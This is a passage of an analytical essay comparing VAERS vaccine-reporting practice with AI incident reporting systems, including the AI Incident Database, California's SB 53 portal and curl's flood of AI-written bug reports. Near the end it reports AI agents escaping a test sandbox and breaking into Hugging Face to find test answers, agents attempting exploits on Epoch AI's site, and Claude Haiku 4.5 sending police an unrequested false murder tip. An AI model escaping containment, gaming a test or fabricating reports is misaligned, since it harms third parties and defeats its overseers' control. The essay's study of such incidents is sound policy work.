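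Anyone can send a report, and nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the problem. The *Guide to Interpreting VAERS Data* from HHS, the health department that oversees both agencies, encourages doctors to report problems even if they don't believe the vaccine was responsible. A report's central claim is therefore only that something happened after a vaccination. If a baby has a seizure the day after a shot, the report is true even if the seizure would have happened anyway. Such coincidences resemble the friendly aircraft that the Ground Observer Corps reported, except that VAERS invites such reports on purpose, because nobody can tell in advance which problems are coincidences.

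### From the form to the database

The form asks for the patient's age and sex, the vaccine, when and where the patient received it, when the symptoms began and what happened next. Most people report voluntarily, but the law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain events.

The online form once had only very basic checks. In *On Using VAERS* (2006), a British blogger describes reporting that a vaccine had turned his daughter into Wonder Woman. The form flagged an error when he dated the reaction before her birth, but not when he gave her age at vaccination as 18 months, although the dates he entered were only six months apart. It didn't require contact details, and it let him file from another country.

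A trained coder then reads each report and assigns standard medical terms to it, as *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* explains. This lets analysts count together reports that describe the same symptom in different words. The codes do not confirm a diagnosis, and a report may be coded as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, only because the reporter used that name.

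Staff follow up mainly on serious reports, which include deaths, life-threatening illnesses, hospital stays and permanent disabilities. These make up less than 10% to 15% of American reports, according to the FactCheck.org article *What VAERS Can and Can't Do*. Staff routinely request medical records for serious reports submitted by doctors and the public, while manufacturers have to review the records themselves before they report (*Adverse events after vaccination among HIV-positive persons, 1990–2016* describes both procedures). Morris notes that some serious reports are never independently verified and that staff rarely follow up on non-serious ones, especially when many reports are arriving.

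Many reports lack the clinical detail staff need to confirm what illness the patient had. Scientists who investigate the reported events find that most have no association with vaccination, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Anyone who took the coded reports at face value would therefore overestimate both the number of confirmed illnesses and how often vaccines caused them.

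### The doctor who became the Hulk

In the early 2000s, the American anesthesiologist James Laidler reported to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Hulk. VICE's *Anti-Vaxxers Misuse Federal Data to Falsely Claim COVID Vaccines Are Dangerous* recounts that he described his skin turning green and his muscles growing. VAERS accepted the report, which he had filed to show that the system would accept anything.

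A VAERS representative noticed the report, called Laidler to discuss the database's limitations, and asked for permission to delete it. He agreed. The blog post *On the uselessness of chelation therapy for autism, update* (2005) quotes Laidler as saying that the report would still be in the database if he had refused. That may be right, but his experiment didn't test it because he gave permission.

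Laidler's report was easy to spot because it described something impossible. A report of an invented fever and rash would have looked like thousands of genuine ones, and staff would probably never have called about it. According to CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, staff may now review reports that appear fabricated before adding them to the database, but a plausible false report would not prompt this review. FactCheck.org puts hoaxes at less than 1% of reports, but that figure covers only the obvious ones.

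HHS's *What is VAERS and what does it do* responds to the Hulk story by arguing that an occasional false report does not keep VAERS from finding possible problems, which other systems and experts then evaluate. This argument is fair for a few scattered hoaxes but weaker when many people report the same thing.

Laidler also worried about reporting campaigns. He wrote that since at least 1998, autism advocacy groups had encouraged people to report autistic children as injured by vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. Most of these people presumably believed what they wrote, and the children really were autistic. But the campaign added duplicate and spurious reports to the database, and a sincere campaign can distort the numbers far more than one doctor's false report of turning into the Hulk.

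### Finding a pattern

Some vaccines are much more widely used than others, so analysts can't rely on report counts alone. They often check whether a symptom makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one vaccine, a method called disproportionality analysis. The most common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

In an invented example, VAERS has 1,000 reports about a new vaccine and 10,000 about all the others:

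| | Reports that mention the symptom | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other vaccines | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The symptom appears in 3% of reports about the new vaccine and 1% of reports about the others:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 3

A PRR of 1 would mean that the symptom was equally prominent in both groups. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) uses the customary test for a signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. The test requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 29, so the symptom easily qualifies as a signal.

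If the new vaccine had only 100 reports and three of them mentioned the symptom, the PRR would still be 3. But chi-squared would be about 2, and the symptom would not qualify, since one or two chance reports could account for the difference.

Another method, empirical Bayes, deals with small numbers more gradually. It compares the actual number of reports of a symptom with the number expected if the symptom appeared in the same share of reports for every vaccine. In the original example, 130 of all 11,000 reports mention the symptom, so about 12 of the new vaccine's 1,000 reports would be expected to mention it, but 30 do. The method moves the ratio of actual to expected reports closer to 1, especially when there are few reports. Analysts typically flag a symptom only if the method gives at least a 95% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Morris points out that this produces fewer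 false alarms but misses some real problems, as any stricter screening does.

Some researchers count a signal only if several formulas flag it. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2026) requires four to agree, which reduces the risk that a quirk of one formula causes a false alarm. Agreement among the four does not corroborate the signal, though, because they all use the same reports.

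### Why a ratio of 3 does not mean triple the risk

The 1,000 in the example is the number of reports, not the number of people who had the vaccine. The PRR would be 3 whether 50,000 people had the vaccine or 50 million. VAERS has no count of the people who had the vaccine and stayed well, and no comparison group of people who never had it.

Publicity can also create a signal. Suppose that VAERS had 980 reports about the new vaccine and 10 mentioned the symptom, giving a PRR of about 1. A news program then links the vaccine to the symptom, prompting reports from 20 people who had the symptom but would not otherwise have reported it. Now 30 of 1,000 reports mention the symptom and the PRR is 3, although the symptom has not become more common.

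Reporting rose during the pandemic. Morris cites a study that found 2021 alone accounted for nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990. Reports of sunburn, toothache and abnormal dreams also increased sharply, which is hard to explain as an effect of the vaccines. Publicity contributed to the rise, but people also received a huge number of doses that year, and doctors had a wider legal duty to report problems after COVID-19 vaccines than after others.

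The PRR is fairly robust to a general increase of this kind, because if reports of every symptom triple, each symptom's share stays the same. It can't correct for publicity about one symptom of one vaccine. It would also fail to detect a vaccine that really did make every kind of illness three times as common, because the shares would again stay the same.

Comparing reports across vaccines can also mislead because the vaccines go to different people. Older adults get the shingles vaccine and children get the measles vaccine, so heart attacks will be more common in reports about the shingles vaccine even if the vaccine doesn't cause them.

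When analysts know how many doses people have received, as the CDC did for the COVID-19 vaccines, they can compare the number of reports with the number of cases that would normally occur among that many people. Morris suggests calculating how much underreporting would change the conclusion. If reports arrive at one fifth of an illness's normal rate, for example, the vaccine could be raising the risk only if more than five cases occurred for each one reported. Researchers can then judge whether that much underreporting is plausible for the illness.

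### Six reports that paused a vaccine

In April 2021, regulators paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after VAERS received six reports of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, according to FactCheck.org. This extremely rare condition, which can be fatal, combines blood clots with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. By May 2023, when the last American doses expired, monitoring had identified nine deaths that officials attributed to the vaccine.

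Six reports were enough partly because the condition was unusual. Six extra headaches would not have stood out among the thousands that people report after any vaccination. An open network is therefore much better at finding a rare, distinctive harm than a small increase in a common one.

A network can also reveal a problem while missing a large share of cases. By June 1999, VAERS had received 10 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in babies given RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine. In July, the CDC described 15 cases and recommended postponing further doses. Studies confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Researchers later estimated that VAERS had received reports of only 47% of intussusception cases after RotaShield.

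The reports pointed to a possible problem, but the confirmation came from other sources. One important source today is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the electronic health records of more than 10 million members of nine healthcare organizations. These records can corroborate VAERS reports because they don't depend on anyone deciding to submit a report. Researchers can use them to compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, or to compare the number of cases in the first six weeks after vaccination with the number later.

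### "Hot lots" and other misuses

The National Vaccine Information Center, an anti-vaccination group, once searched VAERS for the lots (manufacturing batches) with the most reports and publicized these "hot lots" as potentially more toxic. Susan Ellenberg, who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004, explained the mistake to FactCheck.org. Lots vary in size, so a lot of 100,000 doses will normally have more reports than one of 3,000.

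Suppose that the large lot has 50 reports and the small one has three. The large lot tops the list, even though it has one report for every 2,000 doses and the small one has one for every 1,000. The group couldn't have corrected for this even if it had wanted to, because the government had published the number of reports but manufacturers keep lot sizes secret.

Other people multiply the number of reports by 100 and present the result as the number of people harmed by vaccines. They cite a 2010 report that said "fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported." Michael Klompas, who co-wrote the report, told FactCheck.org that the figure took into account sore arms and other mild effects that are not worth reporting. Serious problems are much more likely to reach VAERS. An early study estimated that VAERS had received reports of 68% of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine,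 so the right multiplier for those cases would have been about 1.5. For rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the share was below 1%. Multiplying by 100 also counts each coincidental event in the database as 100 injuries.

A third mistake is to treat timing as proof that a vaccine caused an event. Morris cites a study of early VAERS reports in which 45% of the events began on the day of vaccination and 92.5% within two weeks. People are more likely to connect a problem with a vaccine they had yesterday than with one they had months ago, so reports of almost any problem decline with time since vaccination.

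### Should the public see raw reports?

Before 2001, anyone who wanted VAERS data had to file a freedom of information request. The government then put the data online, and in 2006 it added a search tool.

Paul Offit, a vaccine expert at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told FactCheck.org that VAERS should continue, but without public access to its data. He believed misuse of the data had persuaded many people not to get vaccinated and that VAERS had done "far more harm than good." Tom Shimabukuro, then the director of the CDC's Immunization Safety Office, acknowledged the misuse but thought the benefits of transparency outweighed it. However, NewsGuard's *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation*, an article about the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, lists Offit among the experts who considered the risk of manipulation necessary.

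Offit's concern is serious, though it is hard to know how many people refused a vaccine because of VAERS and how many were looking for support for a decision they had already made. Closing the database would stop independent researchers from looking for signals and outsiders from checking what officials said about the reports.

Public access to VAERS data matters when officials' own claims are in dispute. In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, the FDA's chief medical and scientific officer, wrote in a memo mentioning VAERS that COVID-19 vaccination had killed American children. When Morris's paper appeared the next month, the FDA had not yet disclosed how its researchers had reached that conclusion. Outsiders can use the public data to see what kind of reports exist, but settling such a claim would require autopsies and medical records.

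Changing how the government presents the data is more promising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination* (2023) recommends a new name, such as "Vaccination Safety Monitor," because most people think "adverse event" means something the vaccine caused. A new name would not have prevented the "hot lots" mistake, though; the government would have had to publish lot sizes or leave out the lot numbers.

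### Confidentiality and false reports

The U.S. Code forbids the government to release a vaccinated person's name, street address, telephone number or medical records relating to the vaccination to anyone except that person or a legal representative. The representative's contact details are also protected. The definition of protected information doesn't cover the town and state of vaccination, and it doesn't mention a doctor or friend who files the report.

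*Safety of pairwise co-administration of influenza, PCV20, and RZV vaccines in adults* (2026) notes that the public files are de-identified, meaning that details that could reveal who somebody is are removed. Written descriptions are the hardest part to de-identify, because a neighbor might recognize an unnamed patient from an age, a date and an unusual illness. The CDC has removed the free-text fields from foreign reports in the public database at European regulators' request.

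Knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime, punishable by a fine and imprisonment. FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers* quotes the warning on the form, which applies to people who intend to mislead the health department. That wording protects people who make honest mistakes, which is essential in a network that asks them to report things they are unsure about. The threat may discourage some pranksters, but investigators would struggle to enforce it against someone who told a plausible lie and left no genuine contact details.

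### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On May 8, 2025, the CDC and FDA began to publish follow-up reports as well as the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. This gives researchers a fuller account of what happened. But the files now contain more reports of the same events, so a careless reader could mistake the change for a surge in injuries. Anyone counting cases has to group the reports by patient first.

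Access to the unpublished data was also in dispute that year. Peter Marks, who had led the FDA's vaccine division, said that he lost his job partly because he had tried to stop Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, from getting unrestricted access to VAERS. He said he had been willing to make the system more transparent, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. A system that keeps patients' details from the public still has to decide which officials may see them.

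Kennedy, who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, announced larger changes in October 2026. The government proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries to VAERS (Aboulenein, 2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). It also said it would require electronic health records to capture vaccine-related adverse events. The CDC is updating VAERS, partly so that people can report from a phone.

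In *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece for CIDRAP, the physician Jake Scott welcomes easier reporting because few doctors have time to fill in the form during a working day. He objects to the payments because they would reward doctors for attributing an illness to a vaccine without anyone verifying it. Recorded injuries would then rise even if actual injuries did not. Waze had a similar problem when it rewarded drivers for the number of reports, regardless of quality.

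The payments would also make it harder to compare new reports with old ones. If doctors mostly sent in illnesses they already suspected vaccines of causing, those illnesses would make up a larger share of the reports, and the PRR could flag them for that reason alone. Paying doctors to supply medical records for reports already in the system would be a better use of the money, because missing records often prevent reviewers from confirming a case.

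Automatic reporting from health records could help more, and Morris recommends trying it because it would depend less on who decides to report. But that advantage would largely disappear if the software recorded only illnesses that a doctor had already labeled vaccine-related. Even with complete records of illness after vaccination, researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether the vaccine had made the illness more common.

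## How AI incidents are reported today

VAERS accepts nearly every report and leaves most of the checking for later. The AI Incident Database also lets anyone submit an event, and encourages submissions even from people who aren't sure the event qualifies. But its two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide what goes in, and they usually want a published source.

The database labels each of these sources a "report," though most are news articles. They are unlike a plane spotter's phone call because a journalist has normally heard the first account and decided it was worth publishing.

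### From a news article to a numbered incident

The submission form asks for the source's web address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then has to decide whether the event belongs in the database. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give five questions for this:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
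3. Did the AI help to cause the harm?
4. Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question rules out events that involve AI but are not caused by it, such as when a company's AI program exposes employees' data because of ordinary lax access controls.

The fourth rules out much more. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. Neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on, so a user who recognizes dangerous medical advice and ignores it would have nothing to submit. Even thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage are not an incident unless the outage did consequential damage, such as interrupting emergency care.

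For the fifth question, editors prefer public documents such as court filings and regulators' notices, then independent journalism. Firsthand social media posts come last, and editors accept one only if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. They try to avoid screenshots when they can't establish where the image came from and whether anyone altered it.

This is a sensible defense against hoaxes like the forged GPT-4o error message. It also means that someone whose only evidence is a private chat has to interest a journalist, file a lawsuit or post the chat publicly before the database's editors are likely to give it much attention. A hoax that fools a reporter can still get into the database. If later coverage undermines a story, the editors revise or remove the entry.

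The editors record public allegations without trying to verify every claim, which is why many titles contain the word "reportedly." They state wrongdoing as fact only when a court or regulator has formally found it. An entry in the database is therefore weaker evidence than a VAERS case that staff have confirmed from medical records, and counting entries can't establish the database's precision.

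### One incident or 20,000?

Before creating an incident record, an editor searches the existing ones for the same event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor files the regulator's notice under the same incident number as the original news story. A later lawsuit or apology also goes under that number.

This works well for a traffic obstruction, which happens once in one place. Chatbots are harder, because the same system can fail thousands of people in much the same way. The database has a category, the "variant," for separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that sources often lack the details to tell one event from another. Even car crashes can be difficult to separate when an investigation describes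 them as a group.

Incidents vary enormously in size. In early 2026, scammers used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to get money for invented vet bills from two Florida households, and each case has its own incident number. A Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people also has one number, so counting incidents gives the two dog scams twice as much weight as the romance scam.

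### How large the database is, and who fills it

In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database home page was 1828. The actual count of incidents is slightly lower, because editors retire a number when they find two entries describing the same event. The database had 962 incidents in March 2025, so it almost doubled in 20 months.

The editors produced much of that growth. The leaderboard lists 902 new incidents from Atherton, 156 from all anonymous submitters combined, and 93 from the next named contributor, a former editor. The open form has not brought in anything like the steady flow of reports that eBird or VAERS gets, and the database depends heavily on one person's work.

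In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) acknowledges that searching one country's press more closely affects the incident counts. After noticing stories about fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton worked backward through the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The search was useful because international media had paid little attention to most of these events, but anyone who saw only the totals might think that Kosovo had a tenth of the world's AI incidents.

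### What the news leaves out

The AI Incident Database has always depended on publicity. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* says that a research assistant built much of the early collection by searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results. It advises readers to treat the contents as "public incidents," those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, rather than a record of every incident the industry knows about.

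In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined what such a collection is good for. They analyzed all 962 incidents in the database at the time and their 4,743 sources. Each incident had between 1 and 58 sources, with an average of about five.

The database's founders had hoped that developers would learn from each other's mistakes, as airlines do. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for this. They describe one exception, the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Another researcher identified 24 sources of risk in that case, but only because official crash investigators had published their findings, and most AI failures have no such investigation.

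Richards and colleagues found the database more useful for studying what happens after a failure. Editors had tagged a source as a response for only 48 of the incidents, and it was usually a public acknowledgment from the developer or the organization using the system. Knowing who was responsible didn't seem to lead to a stronger response. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people produced the strongest demands for new laws. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organizations got fuller responses than individual users did.

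The figure of 48 probably understates how often companies respond, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and a company can fix a fault without announcing it. Still, a person who gets a failure into the newspapers and then the database cannot count on the company to respond.

The study can't show how many failures never reach the news. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English. They expect it to miss harm inside private organizations and harm that looks like ordinary administration. This suggests that it also underrepresents incidents in private chatbot conversations, except those that end in a death or a lawsuit.

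Software can collect many more news stories than two editors can. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The monitor covers a broader class of events because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Like the database, it is built from news articles, so it misses incidents that the news doesn't cover.

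Researchers can also collect users' own reports of incidents from social media, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did in a 2026 study of AI systems that appeared to scheme against people's wishes. These posts can reveal failures that no journalist has covered, and users often attach the conversation. But researchers have to judge an image or pasted transcript that anyone could have edited, and they may not know who posted it. The number of posts also rises when a subject becomes popular, just as publicity about a vaccine increases reports to VAERS.

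### California's public channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) created a way for people to report incidents involving frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, directly to a government. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

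The law, as published by the legal website Counsel Stack, requires the form to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The form is about as short as any for reporting AI incidents, but two of the questions are very hard for an outsider to answer. The second requires understanding a legal definition, and only the developer is likely to know the answer to the fourth.

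The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
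- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The examples below show the difference from the AI Incident Database. The answers apply each set of rules to the facts given, and some are open to argument.

| Event | Would the AI Incident Database include it? | Is it a critical safety incident in California? |
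|---|---|---|
| A user ignores a chatbot's dangerous medical advice | Usually not | No |
| A chatbot allegedly reinforces a man's delusions before he attempts suicide | Yes, as Incident 1569 | Probably not |
| Somebody steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Only if AI helped to cause the theft | No |
| AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's systems | Yes | Unclear |

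The second example, which involved GPT-4o and a man in California, is much closer to what ordinary users see than a stolen model is, but the state's portal for reporting AI incidents was not designed for it. CalMatters (2025) reports other complaints about the law's scope, including that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only allows it to review the public's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES has no deadline for reviewing reports from the public.

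Some discretion is reasonable, because anyone can fill in the form and the office could otherwise have to study thousands of complaints about subscriptions. A better rule would let staff quickly reject obviously irrelevant reports, but require them to read every report or at least recheck a random sample of those they set aside. Otherwise, the office can't estimate what share of real incidents it misses.

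### What happened in 2026

Cal OES has to produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The state's list of required reports, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date. The office therefore had no duty to publish figures during the portal's first year. The incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders have had little chance to learn how many people used the portal or what happened to their reports.

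They may not find out from the annual report either, because it only has to cover incidents that the office has reviewed. Staff can leave out any report from the public that they decide not to review. The office could easily publish how many public reports it received and how many it reviewed without revealing anyone's identity or a company's trade secrets.

The best test of the definition so far is an incident from July 2026, described in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). On July 16, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents. The company had been testing their hacking ability in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw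 to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three kinds of event. The fourth requires deception, and it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, but not to provoke an attack on a real company, so that part of the definition was arguably met. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy.

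They object that a developer may need an investigation to answer these questions, while a report is meant to give officials the information to start one. This objection is strong, and it applies even more to the public. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face would have struggled to say whether the attack involved internal use of a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organization, was in a similar position after AI agents from a safety-testing firm attempted exploits on its website in October 2026. Epoch did not name the models in its published account, now Incident 1828, because it had not independently verified which ones they were.

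Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behavior, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security, even if no one was hurt. If only a handful of developers had to report, the number of extra reports could be manageable. A public form with the same criteria would bring in far more irrelevant and false reports, so it would make sense to set different thresholds for developers and the public, or to ask the public only what they saw and leave the legal classification to staff.

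Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI attack a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have used SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the gaps in that definition extend beyond California.

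Reports made under SB 53 are not fully confidential, because state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list risks to the privacy of the person who made the report, who may, for example, have attached a chat about their health.

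### Complaints to other authorities

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities. It also lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the act complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of national regulator that deals with unsafe products. Because these complaints are about breaches of the law, they are less suited to a person who has only seen a chatbot do something alarming.

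In China, reports go to the company first. Wei and Heim explain that a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to give users a channel for reporting problems and to report illegal content to the government. The provider can compare a complaint with its own records, which no outside office can do without its help. But it also controls what officials hear about, except for the illegal content it must report.

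The United States has no general federal office for AI incidents. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes one, with voluntary reporting, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate companies. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could all report, and could choose to share their names only with the staff. The form would have many fields, but very few would be required.

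Americans can already complain to agencies that deal with particular products, as they did to the FTC about chatbots. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs a better-developed system for cars. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (which still requires human supervision), partly because drivers had complained that their cars ran red lights.

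Drivers didn't have to show why the software had failed. They only had to give the agency reason to investigate. Each complaint concerned an identifiable kind of car, several people described the same behavior, and the agency could demand records from the manufacturer. Arnold and Llerena want AI incident laws to include investigative powers too. Those powers would be especially useful for chatbots, because the company often has the only independent record of what its system wrote.

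### Reports made inside AI products

Users can usually report a bad answer most easily through the chatbot's own thumbs-down button or feedback form, without having to find a government website or learn what a critical safety incident is. The company may also be able to see the whole conversation and the model version that produced it, which would settle most doubts about whether the user had edited the transcript.

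In principle, companies are in the best position to screen these reports, but they disclose little about how they do it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, looked for their frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one at OpenAI. The indicator covers what companies tell governments and each other, not what they do when a user presses the thumbs-down button, so it can't show whether a person reads the complaint or how often complaints lead to changes.

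Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It focuses on threats to national security and public safety, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. If one company's users reported that its chatbot was encouraging people to stop taking their medication, the agreement would probably not oblige the company to warn the others.

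When users complained about GPT-4o in public, outsiders could see that many people had the same problem. If those users had all pressed a feedback button instead, only OpenAI could have counted the reports.

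## False reports written by AI

Before AI, writing a convincing false report took some knowledge and effort. Streby and colleagues copied most of each fake eBird checklist from real ones. Laidler put less work into his report that a vaccine had turned him into the Hulk, and somebody at VAERS noticed it. Now a person who knows nothing about a subject can have AI write a detailed technical report on it in a minute or two, but an expert still needs as long as before to check it.

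### Invented flaws in curl

curl is a free, open-source program that transfers data over the internet. Until January 2026 it had a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Its maintainers had to investigate each report, usually by trying to reproduce the flaw.

Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says in slides for a talk that reports made up by AI were not a problem two years earlier. By May 2025 they had become enough of a problem that Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn, "I'm fed up." According to heise online's *curl*, the reports seemed plausible and took a lot of effort to reproduce before they turned out to be nonsense. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions within 16 hours and had received 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

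Twenty reports in a morning would be few for VAERS. But if each of the seven took two hours to check, they would have taken up 14 of those 16 hours. If a false report takes two minutes to generate and two hours to check, one person could generate 30 in an hour, and the maintainers would need 60 hours to check them.

Stenberg estimated in his slides that 30% to 70% of submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated material, but noted that the exact rate is hard to assess. An exact rate would still not give the share of false reports, because people also write bad reports without AI. Stenberg said in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about open-source software, that every report was labeled critical, so the senders' ratings did not help in deciding what to read first.

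Many of the senders seem to have been sincere. Stenberg thinks they believed they had found something, partly because AI companies had advertised that this was possible, and couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. They resemble the eBird beginners who report the rare woodpecker, but those beginners did see a bird, whereas a report written by AI may not be based on any real observation.

The maintainers tried three cheaper remedies before they gave up the rewards:

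- They added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
- They banned people who sent slop. A banned user could open a new account the next day.
- They shamed people in public. This helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

The question about AI could only identify people who answered it honestly. Shaming is harder on honest people than it looks, because a student who makes one mistake under a real name has a reputation to lose, while someone who sends 50 reports under invented names does not. VAERS, by contrast, threatens only people who lie on purpose.

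curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, explains that rewards had given people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith." The project still welcomes valid reports without paying for them. Stenberg's hopes for the change were modest. He told heise online that it might slow the torrent "somewhat."

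The maintainers remained open to using AI. Stenberg's slides describe work with Aisle Research and ZeroPath, which make AI tools for analyzing code. A few months later, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, offered Stenberg access to Anthropic's latest model, and he accepted because he wanted to see what it could find in curl. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. In a passage quoted in the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg was amused by the word "confirmed" because the confirmation came from the AI itself.

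The complaint is fair, because an AI that checks its own finding may catch some mistakes but doesn't corroborate it, and the maintainers still had to check all five. Even so, five findings in one report from a known source are much easier to handle than five from strangers who may never answer a question. By 2026 curl's maintainers were receiving both kinds of AI-assisted report, and a rule against AI would have stopped the more useful kind first, because those senders didn't hide their use of AI.

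### A murder tip from a software test

The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where people can send tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, sent the site a false tip.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude submitted the tip during an automated test, though nobody had asked for one. Anthropic was having Claude make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The company had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything "destructive," but not from submitting forms.

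Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the page contained no description of the killer. A detective who compared the tip with the page might have noticed this, much as a programmer could have spotted the invalid code in the forged GPT-4o error message. But the missing description would have been weak evidence of a hoax, since a real witness could have heard one elsewhere.

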